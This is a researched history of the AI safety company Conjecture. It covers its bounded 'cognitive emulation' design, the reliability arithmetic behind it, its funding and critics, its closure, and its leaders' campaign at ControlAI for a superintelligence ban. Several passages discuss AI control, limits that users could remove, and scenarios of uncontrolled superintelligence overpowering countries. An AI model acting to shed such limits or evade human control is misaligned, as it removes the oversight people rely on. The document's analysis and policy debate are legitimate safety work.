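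Conjecture also ruled out several common practices. It would not rely on the most capable model available or let agents act without a person involved. It would not train a whole system at once to maximise success, because a process that nobody understood would then shape the system's goals and behaviour. Conjecture considered it an advantage that the resulting systems would be less powerful than superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

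### Boundedness, alignment and misuse

A system is bounded if people know its limits before they use it, whether or not it is aligned. A pocket calculator is bounded because everyone knows it cannot empty a bank account, but it has no goals to align. A superintelligence devoted to human welfare would be aligned but not bounded.

Leahy and Alfour aimed for boundedness because they thought it far simpler to achieve. They did not expect CoEm systems to be safe without supervision, but hoped that people could use them to make faster progress on alignment. In 2024 Leahy called the goal "Control", meaning AI that does exactly what people tell it. He added that nobody had a solution to alignment.

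An AI that does exactly what people tell it will also carry out harmful instructions. Conjecture acknowledged in a footnote that a malicious or negligent user could still cause a disaster, and a few months later it described the aim as moving from a risk of misalignment to a risk of misuse. That would be an improvement if misuse is easier to prevent, which it may be, since police, courts and employers have long experience with people who misuse powerful tools.

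The limits might also be easy to remove. Leahy discussed this in April 2023 on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, in *Connor Leahy on AGI and Cognitive Emulation* (2023). *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* quotes him as expecting that someone could make a CoEm system superhumanly intelligent just by changing variables, and "then you're screwed". He promised safety only for a responsible user who followed the exact protocol, which someone who stole the software would not have to do.

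Leahy said he would use such a system to produce enormous economic value and offer other people whatever they wanted if they agreed not to build AGI. He also said he would work closely with governments to keep the system secure. The critic who quoted him replied that outsiders would have to trust that the system was safe, as they did with any other company's model, and that OpenAI had also presented itself as the responsible developer.

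Human-level ability is not much of a limit by itself, since software can run faster than a person and in many copies. Several readers made this point in the comments on *Cognitive Emulation* at LessWrong, an online forum for rationalists. Leahy made a similar point in a 2023 Clearer Thinking interview, *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?*, where he said he thought 1,000 sociopaths as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann could probably destroy the world. A bounded system would therefore need limits on its speed and number of copies, which the proposal did not set.

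### How reliable each step must be

Long chains of steps are fragile. If every step succeeds with probability p, failures are independent and a single failure ruins the task, then a task with n steps succeeds with probability

P = pⁿ

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

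A chain of 100 steps usually fails if each step works 99 times out of 100. For a 99% chance of completing all 100, each step's probability of success must be the hundredth root of 0.99, or about 0.9999, which allows only about one failure in 10,000 attempts.

In February 2024 Leahy wrote that if a CoEm system could do a task once, it could do it "arbitrarily many times without fault". By this formula, that requires p to be exactly 1, because for any smaller p the chance of a run without errors falls towards zero as the run gets longer. Ordinary code comes close when its input never changes. In real work the inputs vary, and a model that has read one invoice correctly may misread the next.

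After n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that a step's failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a step is even 99.99% reliable therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, on inputs like those it will receive in use. Leahy gave no test results or error rates to support his claim. The same post was also meant to attract business customers, and the claim reads more like a sales pitch than a finding.

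### Objections to the proposal

Many readers wanted an example. In *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal*, three readers asked what the building blocks were, what a CoEm experiment would look like and how Conjecture intended to reduce Magic. Conjecture promised to answer in a follow-up post within a couple of weeks, and a later commenter asked whether the post was still coming. One reader of *Cognitive Emulation* wrote that the proposal sounded like a wish, because there would not be much of an alignment problem if researchers knew how to build human-like systems without Magic. Conjecture's secrecy fit its policy on risky findings, but it left outsiders unable to tell whether the company had a method.

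One reader, an amateur chess player, questioned whether human skill is as easy to inspect as the proposal implied. The player looked only a few moves ahead, no further than when they were a beginner, and had improved mainly by developing an intuition for good moves that was impossible to put into words. AlphaZero, a neural network program from DeepMind, seemed to play in much the same way. If so, a system that played chess well in the way humans do would have a large opaque component. Leahy and Alfour had partly conceded this by counting human intuition as Magic. They also admitted that AlphaZero was far stronger than Deep Blue, an earlier program that had taken a lot of specialised human work.

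Leahy later said that some problems, such as recognising a dog, are extremely hard to solve with ordinary code. His rule was to use as much code as possible and put tight limits on the neural components. That is sensible engineering, but nobody knows how much of a difficult job code can do. Conjecture wanted its systems to speed up alignment research, and original research may depend on intuition even more than chess does.

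Researchers still disagree about how human-like language models are. In Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that thinks in non-human ways. The philosopher Chandra Sripada argues in Mindscape's *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026) that language models think more like humans than people usually suppose. Mitchell's view supports Conjecture's complaint about existing models. But even if Sripada is right, those models are not necessarily bounded, since a model can think like a person and still have limits that nobody knows.

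Splitting a system into components doesn't make the components transparent either. One LessWrong commenter argued that designers have to show that each particular architecture is easier to interpret and control. In the invoice example, the trace shows that the model reported $18,000 but not why. This matters little for such a narrow step, because testers can try a wide range of invoices, but it would matter much more for a step such as proposing a new experiment.

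Understanding a system today may also not be enough to predict what it can do later. The three readers who sent Conjecture their questions gave the example of a neuroscientist who fully understood a two-year-old's brain. The neuroscientist would know what the child could do now, but not what the same person could do at 30. A system that never learns while in use would avoid this problem. However, Leahy had argued at MIT that AGI would learn as it went along, so a system without that ability might not be able to do everything he wanted.

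Many readers worried most that Conjecture would be too late. One guessed that the project would take 10 to 15 years, while ordinary machine learning would become catastrophically dangerous within about five, and thought that finishing in two or three years would cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. This reader was too pessimistic about the proposal itself, having assumed that Conjecture would have to model the brain's circuits, which it had said it would not do. Leahy and Alfour still agreed that their approach was a slower way to reach AGI.

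Another reader thought that small organizations do the most good by producing components that others can add to their own systems, as Conjecture had with interpretability, and that cognitive emulation would be useful only if the company was extraordinarily successful. Someone replied that this was a reason to try it, since few people take such risks. Leahy later answered the competition problem by saying that governments had to stop reckless developers, which made his technical plan depend on political success. He also said that choosing capable but opaque systems over understandable ones was a political decision.

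### The cognitive software roadmap

In December 2024 the company published a much more detailed plan, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024), which presented AI as a software problem. Leahy and Alfour wanted developers to be able to write, test and repair "cognitive programs", meaning instructions that an intern could follow from a sheet of paper but ordinary code could not yet carry out. Cognitive emulation was now the last of the plan's five phases.

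In the first phase, Leahy and Alfour built Tactics, an online platform that handled servers, databases and logins so that a developer could use a language model with a single line of code. They had found that poor infrastructure slowed their researchers down more than a lack of ideas did.

In the second phase, Leahy and Alfour would develop CTAC, their own language for such programs, somewhere between a programming language and a written prompt. They took ideas from Ltac, a language for writing computer-checked proofs, which has a "try" command that attempts a step and restores the previous state if the step fails. They wanted similar commands for AI, including one that would examine the recent trace and, if something seemed wrong, pause the program so that a person could look at it.

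The third phase involved adding more tasks of similar difficulty while keeping track of the whole system. Leahy and Alfour's example was Voyager, a research system in which GPT-4 played the video game Minecraft by writing short programs. Voyager saved these programs as skills and reused them in later ones, so it could learn new things without changing the network, and people could read what it had learned. Its early skills, such as crafting a chest, were sensible, but it later produced clumsy ones, including a program for catching exactly five fish safely. The two concluded that people needed to supervise such a library, and could do so by reviewing a program before it ran, interrupting it while it was running and studying its trace afterwards.

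The fourth phase dealt with changes to the network itself, which harder tasks might require. Leahy and Alfour wanted to teach a model one piece of knowledge at a time, check what else it had inferred and undo the change if necessary. Ideally they would start with an "empty language model", trained on patterns but not on facts. Conjecture could not afford to develop one, so its researchers were trying to predict what existing models would learn from fine-tuning. Leahy and Alfour called this work highly speculative, though they reported significant progress.

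Programs would emulate human thinking more fully only in the fifth phase. Mathematicians mostly teach each other in person the techniques they use to find proofs, and one milestone would be to turn these techniques into reusable software.

The roadmap was more specific and more modest than Leahy's post ten months earlier. In February he had described basic steps that worked with perfect accuracy. In December he and Alfour called CTAC an early proof of concept and wrote that a lot of research remained before cognitive emulation. But they also said that the phases overlapped and that they had already done a fair amount of work on the last two. They again published no error rates, but outsiders could now try some of the software. Later that month, Conjecture published two short guides to making games with Tactics.

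Some readers objected that Conjecture was leaving the hardest part until last, since experience with short, readable programs might reveal little about an AI that could modify itself. Leahy replied that the aim was to make such problems irrelevant, because developers who could not predict a system's behaviour could decide not to build it. This works only if every developer makes the same decision. Leahy and Alfour's plan assumed that nobody would go straight to superintelligence, and it left misuse and negligence unsolved.

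### How later agents became reliable

AutoGPT, an early agent program, was close to the opposite of what Conjecture wanted. As Leahy explained to Clearer Thinking in June 2023, it prompted GPT-4 to plan how to reach a goal, carried out the first action, such as a web search, and gave GPT-4 the result so that it could choose the next action. By default, a person had to approve each action. Leahy thought systems of this type were how the world would end. Existing versions were too weak to be that dangerous, but he considered the remaining problems a matter of engineering.

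The agents of 2025 and 2026 use much the same loop with far better models. Their developers made them more reliable partly through reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for succeeding at long tasks with results a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes its tests. This is very close to the whole-system training that Conjecture had ruled out. Agents also learned to check their own work and try again after a mistake. By late 2026 the best ones often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

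Recovering from mistakes makes a large difference to the arithmetic. Suppose that each step works 99% of the time, that the agent notices nine out of ten failures and that it can then repeat the step once. The success rate per step becomes

0.99 + (0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 0.9989

The chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%, although the model is no better at any single attempt. A CoEm system could benefit in the same way, and the "try" command in Ltac is a simple example of how. So long tasks need good error detection at least as much as nearly perfect steps.

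Readers who doubted that cognitive emulation could compete correctly predicted that developers would find a faster way to build useful AI. Modern agents commonly use some of the practices Conjecture recommended, including automatic tests, activity logs and ordinary code for jobs that code does well. Software engineers used all of these long before 2023, so their use in agents is not evidence of Conjecture's influence.

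The success of these agents is much weaker evidence about whether Conjecture was right about safety. A success rate measures how often an agent completes its assigned task, whereas boundedness concerns everything else the agent might do. An agent can finish 99% of its tasks and still do something in the remaining 1% that its developers had thought impossible. The two designs also did not compete on equal terms, since the large AI companies spent billions of dollars on theirs and Conjecture had about 20 employees.

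## Conjecture's funding, products and closure

Conjecture's founders planned to pay for alignment research with venture capital at first and with software sales later. At its launch, Conjecture argued that a for-profit company could raise money quickly while keeping as much freedom as possible to expand its research. If many investors were interested, the founders could choose those who supported their aims.

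### Investors and control

The launch announcement listed seven investors. Nat Friedman had been chief executive of GitHub, a code-sharing site, and Daniel Gross had co-founded a startup accelerator. Patrick and John Collison had founded the payments company Stripe. The others were Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, Arthur Breitman, a founder of the cryptocurrency Tezos, and Sam Bankman-Fried. Gabriel Alfour had already worked on Tezos as chief executive of Marigold, a company of more than 30 people that helped develop the currency's core software.

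The company took questions from readers over the launch weekend in *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (adamShimi, 2022). Leahy told readers who doubted the choice of venture capital that the founders had wanted at least $10 million quickly. He said charitable funders were good at small and medium grants but seldom gave that much to an unproven team with unusual ideas. They had also attached more conditions than the investors he met, which had surprised some of his colleagues. The FTX Future Fund did not exist when the founders started looking for money. He added that the company would change its strategy if charitable funders offered $200 million a year for alignment work.

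He wanted Conjecture to be able, within five years, to use a billion dollars to set up many teams of three to ten people, each working on a different approach to alignment.

The founders kept control through a supermajority of the voting shares. Leahy had the only seat on the board, with a triple vote if the board ever grew. In June 2023 venture investors owned about a third of the company.

### How much it raised, and when it began

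The best-supported figure for Conjecture's funding is about $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors. It comes from *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, an anonymous critique from June 2023. The critics had sent Conjecture a draft. The company objected to much of it, but its published reply did not dispute the sum. This is weak support at best, because Conjecture declined to answer point by point.

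Longterm Wiki's *Conjecture — Total Funding Raised* gives the total as $25 million by December 2022, but the wiki's own check in March 2026 rated that figure unverifiable. The page cited from Conjecture's website contained no financial information.

Sources also disagree about when the company started. The critics wrote that it began in late 2021 with a team of four. Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) dates its formation to March 2022. Leahy wrote around the launch that it had been "in the making" for close to a year. These accounts are consistent if the founders spent several months planning and hiring before the company formally began.

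| Date | People | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | 4 | *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* |
| March 2022 | 8 (3 founders, 5 employees) | Conjecture |
| June 2023 | at least 22 | *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, from LinkedIn |
| February 2024 | 20 | Leahy |

McAleese's unchanged figure of ten people counts only researchers, so it does not show whether the whole staff had shrunk by 2025.

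If an employee cost $300,000 a year, as the funding overview assumed, a team of 20 would cost $6 million a year, and $10 million would last 20 months. Conjecture lasted about four years, which would have cost $24 million at that size. This rough calculation suggests that the company had other income, paid less than the overview assumed or became much smaller. It doesn't show which of these happened, and it doesn't support the $25 million figure, since revenue or a smaller team would explain the gap just as well.

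### Selling software

In April 2022 Leahy did not know what the company would sell. It planned to spend its first months on infrastructure and models, then build prototypes of online services and develop the ones people liked. He said investors wanted progress more than early profit, and that AI was moving too fast for the company to settle on one product.

He expected sales to interfere little with research. Separate teams would build the products on the company's internal models, so alignment researchers could continue their work. He thought products would be easy, with commercial opportunities "falling from the sky like candy". Conjecture would avoid advancing the state of the art, because existing models already offered more opportunities than anyone could use.

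Despite what Leahy had said about charitable funders, the founders did not follow this plan at first and spent much of 2022 trying to raise money from them. In August they discussed their strategy at length in a Slack channel with the FTX Future Fund's staff and about 15 of its regrantors. The critics reported that Conjecture tried to raise a second large round from investors connected with effective altruism, mostly failed, and then returned to ordinary venture capital. FTX collapsed that November, which removed one of the few funders that might have paid for a large expansion.

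By then Conjecture wished it had built products earlier and raised more from venture investors. It had started a product team and was setting up a separate brand, Lemma Labs, to make many demonstrations quickly and see which ones testers liked. It was also recruiting for at least nine roles.

Conjecture's first known product was Verbalize, an online speech-to-text service from early 2023. The critics found it easy to use but thought it was no more powerful than free alternatives such as OpenAI's Whisper, though they knew of no detailed comparison. They estimated that a third of the staff worked on products.

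The critics also objected to the whole strategy, because if Conjecture found a good product, a competitor could copy it and run it on a better model from OpenAI. Conjecture would then have to pay OpenAI for access or train an equally good model, which would add to the race it wanted to slow. They conceded that some products might be hard to copy, but not a transcription service, which had several established rivals.

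Cognitive emulation gave the company something more distinctive to sell. In February 2024 Leahy argued that businesses wanted AI that reliably carried out instructions, not "a quirky brain in a jar with a personality disorder". He said the company was already working with its first enterprise customers, whom he did not name, and wanted a few more, especially those that needed very high reliability. By December 2024 Conjecture was also offering developers its Tactics platform. Neither announcement gave sales figures, so there is evidence that Conjecture had products and some customers, but not that its business could support 20 people.

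### The anonymous critique of June 2023

*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* advised people not to work at Conjecture. A few days later, its two writers softened this to a general preference for most other AI safety organizations. They also wanted funders to wait until Conjecture had better governance and results. They described themselves as a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience and a non-technical member of the effective altruism community, and stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers. They had already criticised Redwood Research, another organization with similar funding.

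They thought most of Conjecture's research was poor. In their view, it consisted of isolated observations that nobody had properly tested or built on, and all of it together would at best match one workshop paper, which is held to a lower standard than a conference paper. They noted that Redwood had also hired people with little research experience but had produced more rigorous papers. They also pointed out that nobody at Conjecture had a record like that of Paul Christiano, who had helped develop a widely used method of training AI on human preferences before founding the Alignment Research Center.

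One commenter, who had never worked at Conjecture, replied that a company looking for rare breakthroughs will mostly produce failures, and that Conjecture's short reports were never meant to be conference papers. The commenter added that only about eight people had worked on the public research, and that their work on singular value decomposition and sparse coding had led several independent researchers to change direction. Another reader asked how funders could choose if every weak record could be excused this way, and argued that anyone defending such a company should give reasons to expect a breakthrough from that particular team.

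That was a fair demand in June 2023, but the critics mentioned Conjecture's most important result, the sparse autoencoder report, only in passing. An outsider could hardly have recognised its importance so soon, since the papers that developed the method began to appear about three months later. The critics were right that the company's average result was weak, as its own leaders had written the previous November, but for a research group of this kind the best result matters more than the average.

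The critics and the company's defender also disagreed about how well Conjecture trained its employees. The critics thought a university or a large technology company would train people better, since Conjecture's senior staff had little experience and too much to do. The defender asked several current and former employees, who expected Conjecture to be better preparation for alignment work than an ordinary team at Google. Beren Millidge agrees in hindsight about his own case, and in *Intellectual Progress in 2025* (2026) he counts joining Conjecture and taking up interpretability among his achievements of the decade.

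### Candour, growth and policy work

The most serious accusation was that Leahy told people what they wanted to hear. One experienced researcher recalled him saying that he would tell investors the company was very interested in products, when its main focus was safety. The critics said several other sources had confirmed that Conjecture described itself as much more of a product company to investors than to effective altruists. They would not identify any of these sources.

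The commenter who defended the research had heard the opposite from current and former staff, who said Leahy was very direct about wanting to prevent catastrophe and that every investor knew it. Outsiders can't settle this, because both accounts depend on private conversations. Complete concealment is implausible, though, because Conjecture said in its launch announcement that alignment research was its primary goal, and named its investors on the same page. Leahy could still have emphasised different things to different people, and the critics said in a later comment that this was what they meant.

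Their other evidence about Leahy's character was weaker. In 2019, as an undergraduate, he announced that he had reproduced OpenAI's GPT-2. His model scored 43.79 on a standard measure of prediction error, compared with 18.34 for the original and 29.41 for the smallest version of GPT-2. He soon explained publicly that he had made beginner's mistakes in testing it. The episode shows that he once published too quickly and then admitted it, three years before Conjecture existed.

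The critics also thought Conjecture had grown too fast. Startups usually stay small until they have a product that customers want, and a research group should arguably stay small until it has a direction worth pursuing. By the time of the critique, Conjecture had already switched from interpretability to cognitive emulation, and many of its interpretability researchers had left as a result. The critics expected it to change direction again and thought a large staff would make that harder. One reader replied that a company needed many engineers to stay just behind the state of the art.

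Growth also made governance more important. Under the company's secrecy rules, only Leahy could see every project, so other employees might not know enough to object to the company's strategy. The critics suggested giving control to an independent board if the company became valuable enough or if human-level AI seemed close. They also thought that participants in training programmes Conjecture sponsored, including SERI MATS, might become reluctant to criticise the company.

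Finally, the critics had heard that Conjecture presented itself to governments as a leading voice in AI safety, which they said it was not, and that its outreach had damaged goodwill toward the field. They gave no details. When a reader asked what counted as an expert, they answered that Conjecture's researchers were not at the level of those at Redwood or the large laboratories, mainly because their research was worse. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI thought this was the wrong standard for talking to governments. The researcher said an adviser needs to have thought hard about the problem and to know the range of opinion in the field, and that Leahy, judging by his talks, did reasonably well at both. The researcher could think of only about ten people who were clearly more expert than Leahy.

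This was the best answer anyone gave to that part of the critique. The critics had treated research ability and policy knowledge as the same thing, and their claim about lost goodwill rested on reports that nobody could check.

### Conjecture's reply

Conjecture's leaders called the draft a "hit piece" and asked the critics to rewrite it as a list of questions. The leaders agreed that the research had been weak, but said the critique dealt with old strategies and barely mentioned the current one, cognitive emulation. The critics replied that Conjecture had published too little about cognitive emulation for anyone to assess it.

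The leaders also believed that most of the material had leaked from the private discussions with FTX's regrantors. The critics denied this, saying that more than 90% of the post came from public information and their own opinions. They removed two details that might have come from those discussions.

A political disagreement lay behind this. Conjecture had criticised effective altruists for supporting OpenAI and Anthropic, and its leaders thought this explained much of the hostility they faced. They argued that anyone worried about a race should campaign for a ban on superintelligence, and pointed out that the critics preferred jobs at laboratories that were trying to build it. The critics answered that they too were worried about those laboratories, and that other companies' faults did not excuse Conjecture's. The second point is true, but a reader deciding where to work has to compare employers,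 and the critics had recommended the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind.

Readers were divided over the post, which had a score of 154 from 136 votes on the Effective Altruism Forum but only 24 from 105 on LessWrong, where many of Conjecture's researchers published. A former EleutherAI colleague of the founders shared the frustration with the research and thought only a few posts, including the one on polytopes, had been as good as he expected from the team. But he found the attacks on Leahy's character unconvincing, though he acknowledged that Leahy was a friend.

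### The last years

There is little dated evidence of what Conjecture did in 2025. The newest article listed on its website is the cognitive software roadmap of December 2024. The page that Longterm Wiki checked on the company's site in March 2026 was a marketing page about safety technology and cognitive emulation. Conjecture had evidently become a product company by then, but no announcement marks a pivot in 2025. The change looks gradual, from a product team in late 2022 to business customers in early 2024 and a platform for developers at the end of that year. Products had been part of the plan since the launch, at first as a way to pay for the research, but they became more important over time, and the company eventually presented its research in the form of products.

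In March 2026 Leahy announced in a retrospective on his website that Conjecture was closing. He was joining ControlAI, where he had been an adviser, as its US director.

### Four possible explanations

Most of the evidence about why Conjecture closed dates from 2022 to 2024, so it reveals more about the company's weaknesses than about the final decision.

Disappointing research clearly caused the earlier change of direction, which came three months after the company's leaders harshly criticized their own work. In February 2024 Leahy said that most of what the company had tried had not worked, but that it had finally found something that did. Cognitive emulation was still far from finished at the end of that year, which may have discouraged the founders, but companies seldom close because of slow progress alone when their owners believe in the work and can fund it.

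Competition probably made it hard for Conjecture to make money. Its main selling point was reliability, and the large laboratories improved the reliability of their general models every few months. By 2026 a customer could often give a general agent a job that might have needed a purpose-built system in 2024. The critics had foreseen a version of this problem in 2023. Without sales figures or an account from a lost customer, the evidence is circumstantial, but competition explains why a company with a sensible product could have struggled to grow.

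There is less reason to blame investor pressure. Investors had no board seat and too few votes to overrule the founders, so they could not have ordered Leahy to sell products or close the company. They could only refuse to invest again. According to the critics, Conjecture's growth slowed in 2023 mainly because it could not raise enough money for its plans. The company had turned towards products in 2022 after charitable funders disappointed it, which suggests that a shortage of money mattered more than any demands from existing investors.

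A change in beliefs is the explanation that best fits Leahy's next job. When Conjecture started, its leaders doubted that they could do much to improve coordination between AI developers. By November 2022 Conjecture said this view had "shifted a lot", because other laboratories had been keener to cooperate than expected. By June 2023 its leaders were calling for a ban on superintelligence, and later that year Leahy worked with ControlAI to argue for a pause. If a safe design could not matter until governments stopped the large laboratories, running a small company to build one was no longer the best use of his time.

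But a chief executive can more easily conclude that politics matters more than his product when the product is not selling. One who changes his mind can also hand a healthy company to someone else, yet Conjecture ended when Leahy left. Most likely, his beliefs explain why he went to ControlAI, and weak sales or a lack of new investment explain why nobody carried on without him. Evidence that Conjecture was profitable or raised money in 2025 would count against this explanation.

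### Where the staff went

Many of the people behind Conjecture's best-known research left years before the company closed. Two people used the name janus, according to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, and both left in late 2022, within months of publishing "Simulators". Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had left by June 2023. One reader who had been defending the company saw Millidge's departure as a bad sign because it suggested high turnover.

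Sharkey and Braun appear to have joined Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and Sid Black the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Millidge appears to have joined Zyphra, a company that develops AI models. If so, all but Millidge moved to organisations that focus mainly on AI safety.

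## Conjecture's leaders turn to political advocacy

Conjecture's leaders were campaigning for limits on AI development three years before the company closed. In March 2023, a month after Leahy and Alfour proposed cognitive emulation, Leahy signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In September he spoke about that risk to the House of Lords, the upper house of the British Parliament. By then the company's anonymous critics had complained that its outreach was damaging goodwill toward the field.

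### From one safe developer to a ban

In October 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis published *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Miotti worked on policy at Conjecture at the time. The paper proposed an international institution with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Its member states would pay for it, share the benefits and enforce a worldwide moratorium on all other advanced AI development. Companies could still build narrow AI, meaning systems for particular jobs. The three did not discuss whether governments would agree to a moratorium or what laws they would need to enforce it.

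In April, Leahy had given his own company a similar role. MAGIC gave that role to governments instead, so outsiders would not have to trust a private company. Countries outside the consortium would still have to trust its members.

The British government invited Leahy to the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. He had worried beforehand that it would fail to deal with systems more capable than people. The countries attending signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm but did not agree to any pause. Around the same time, Leahy and Alfour criticised people who wanted AGI development to stop but would not call for this publicly.

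In October 2024 Leahy, Alfour, Miotti, Adam Shimi and Chris Scammell published *The Compendium*, a long guide that explained the race towards AGI, why they expected it to end in human extinction and what people could do about it. All five had worked at Conjecture. That month Miotti also published *A Narrow Path*, a policy plan that began with preventing superintelligence for 20 years.

Leahy and Alfour published their roadmap for cognitive software just two months later, so they had not yet given up on research. But the roadmap could work only if nobody took a faster route to advanced AI, and preventing that would require a successful campaign.

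### ControlAI's links with Conjecture

*Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, a ControlAI paper by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, dates the organization's founding to October 2023. (ASI means artificial superintelligence.) Accounts differ over who founded it. The best available evidence is that Miotti calls himself its founder and chief executive. Leahy was an adviser before he joined its staff in 2026. Alfour says he originated its strategy, the Direct Institutional Plan, but that alone does not make him a founder.

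Unlike Conjecture, ControlAI is a nonprofit. In the United States it is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can lobby freely but cannot offer donors a tax deduction. The known links between the two organizations are personal and do not show that Conjecture owned or controlled ControlAI.

ControlAI ran three campaigns between its founding and mid-2024, including one against deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). Since the end of 2024 it has campaigned only about extinction. A critic on the LessWrong forum accused its leaders of deception and of deliberately blurring extinction with other issues. Miotti replied with a dated list of speeches, articles and testimony in which he, Leahy and Alfour had discussed extinction openly since 2023. The list is a good answer to the charge of concealment, but a weaker one for the first year, when the group spent effort on a different problem.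 Miotti and his colleagues say the deepfake campaign was sincere.

### The case for politics over research

The argument for leaving research is that superintelligence may come soon, technical methods will not be ready, companies will not stop by themselves, and governments can stop them.

ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* defines superintelligence as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation, and says it could arrive before 2030. A serious possibility of this is enough reason to act now, because treaties take years and governments that wait for certainty about the date will start too late. The argument therefore doesn't depend on reliable forecasts of advanced AI, which have a poor reputation. In 2015, even researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who feared superintelligence, doubted that such forecasts were reliable. A sceptic can still reply that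 an agent which finishes a day's programming is a long way from overpowering a country, but the possibility is much easier to take seriously in 2026 than it was when Conjecture opened.

Conjecture's record seems to support the claim that technical methods will not be ready, since the company tried two and finished neither. But one company with about 20 employees is a small sample. Capable AI might also do much of the missing research, as Leahy and Alfour once hoped their own systems would. Advocates of a ban answer that people would then have to rely on AI before they knew how to make it reliable. Miotti and colleagues add that no plan for building superintelligence safely has broad expert support, whereas everyone can agree that it will not kill anyone if nobody builds it. This lack of consensus is a good reason to demand more evidence from the people who want to build superintelligence,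 though it doesn't show that every plan would fail.

According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all said they would halt or pause development if their safeguards fell behind. The best evidence that they might keep such promises is that companies sometimes hold back a product. Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release, as Ahmed (2026) noted in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* Within about two months, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with added safeguards, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026). Advocates can reply that a company gives up much less by postponing a release or a training run than by leaving the race.

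The weakest premise is that governments can stop the companies. A ban would have to bind both the United States and China or deter whichever stayed out, and governments would give up economic and military advantages to get it. Britain can do little alone. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads ControlAI's campaign there, told Ahmed that the country relied completely on American and Chinese models. A guest commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank, argued that Britain should ban superintelligence at home first and use its standing as host of the 2023 summit to lead other countries.

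Miotti and colleagues think the politics are easier than they look because almost nobody wants to die. Campaigns over abortion or marijuana set one large group against another, but extinction would kill people on both sides, and in rival countries too. In their experience, most lawmakers have never heard the danger explained, and one honest conversation is often enough to persuade them.

This reply persuades only people who already accept that the risk is large. A government that thinks the risk is tiny will mainly see the drawbacks of a ban, and companies have a strong incentive to encourage that view. Miotti has pointed out that Washington lobbyists received nearly $130 million for AI-related work in 2025 and that opponents of AI regulation were raising more than $125 million to spend on elections.

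### What ControlAI thinks its chances are

Miotti and colleagues estimate that ControlAI would have about a 10% chance of achieving an international ban with $50 million a year and about 30% with $500 million. The smaller budget would pay for about 18 people to brief members of Congress, an effort like the British one in every other G7 country, and about $16 million of advertising. That budget is nearly four-fifths of what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2024.

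The estimates are mostly gut feeling, as their authors admit, but they do list six things that have to go right:

- ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while growing very fast.
- Its cost estimates, such as the number of advertisements a dollar buys, hold up.
- The method works at the larger scale and donors keep paying.
- The issue becomes one of the ten most important to the public in the United States and two or three other major countries.
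- Governments act on the danger of superintelligence specifically, without settling for half-measures.
- The result is a ban that the major powers join, or a coalition strong enough to deter those that don't.

A 10% chance that all six happen requires an average chance of about 68% for each, given that the earlier ones have happened (0.68⁶ ≈ 0.10). That seems too high for the fourth and the last. Still, someone who thinks extinction is likely could reasonably prefer a 3% chance of a ban to a slightly better interpretability tool.

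### Signatures and meetings

ControlAI runs its lobbying like a sales operation. Staff contact lawmakers they have never met, brief those who agree to a meeting, ask them to sign a statement and then encourage them to speak or act in parliament. ControlAI tracks a number for each stage, so a new graduate can work on raising it. Miotti and colleagues contrast this with influential books and open letters, which are hard to repeat.

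*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, gives the most detailed account of the British results. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and they declared this conflict of interest. ControlAI began approaching British lawmakers in December 2024 with about three full-time staff and no contacts. By 5 May 2026 it had held more than 160 meetings and had 125 signatories, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Nearly half of the politicians it met who had not already supported the campaign signed afterwards. Politicians who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the idea than their colleagues, so this rate is weak evidence of how the rest of Parliament would respond.

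The Westminster signatories divide almost equally between the two houses, so about 7% of the 650 members of the Commons had signed. Recruitment seems to have slowed. The total passed 100 in the second week of December 2025 (Friedman, 2025, *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*), an average of about eight signatures a month over the first year. It grew by about five a month over the next five months, and in the summer of 2026 ControlAI was still describing it as over 125. The most sympathetic lawmakers may have signed first, or staff may have spent more time getting supporters to speak publicly, which ControlAI had by then begun to count separately.

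lgonza compared this with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, gained about 45 parliamentary supporters a year, roughly half of ControlAI's rate. But the comparison measures how quickly politicians sign things. Friends of the Earth launched its Big Ask campaign for a climate law in May 2005. The government announced a bill 18 months later, and it became law in 2008. ControlAI had no government bill after 18 months, though it had started with a much less familiar issue and a far smaller staff.

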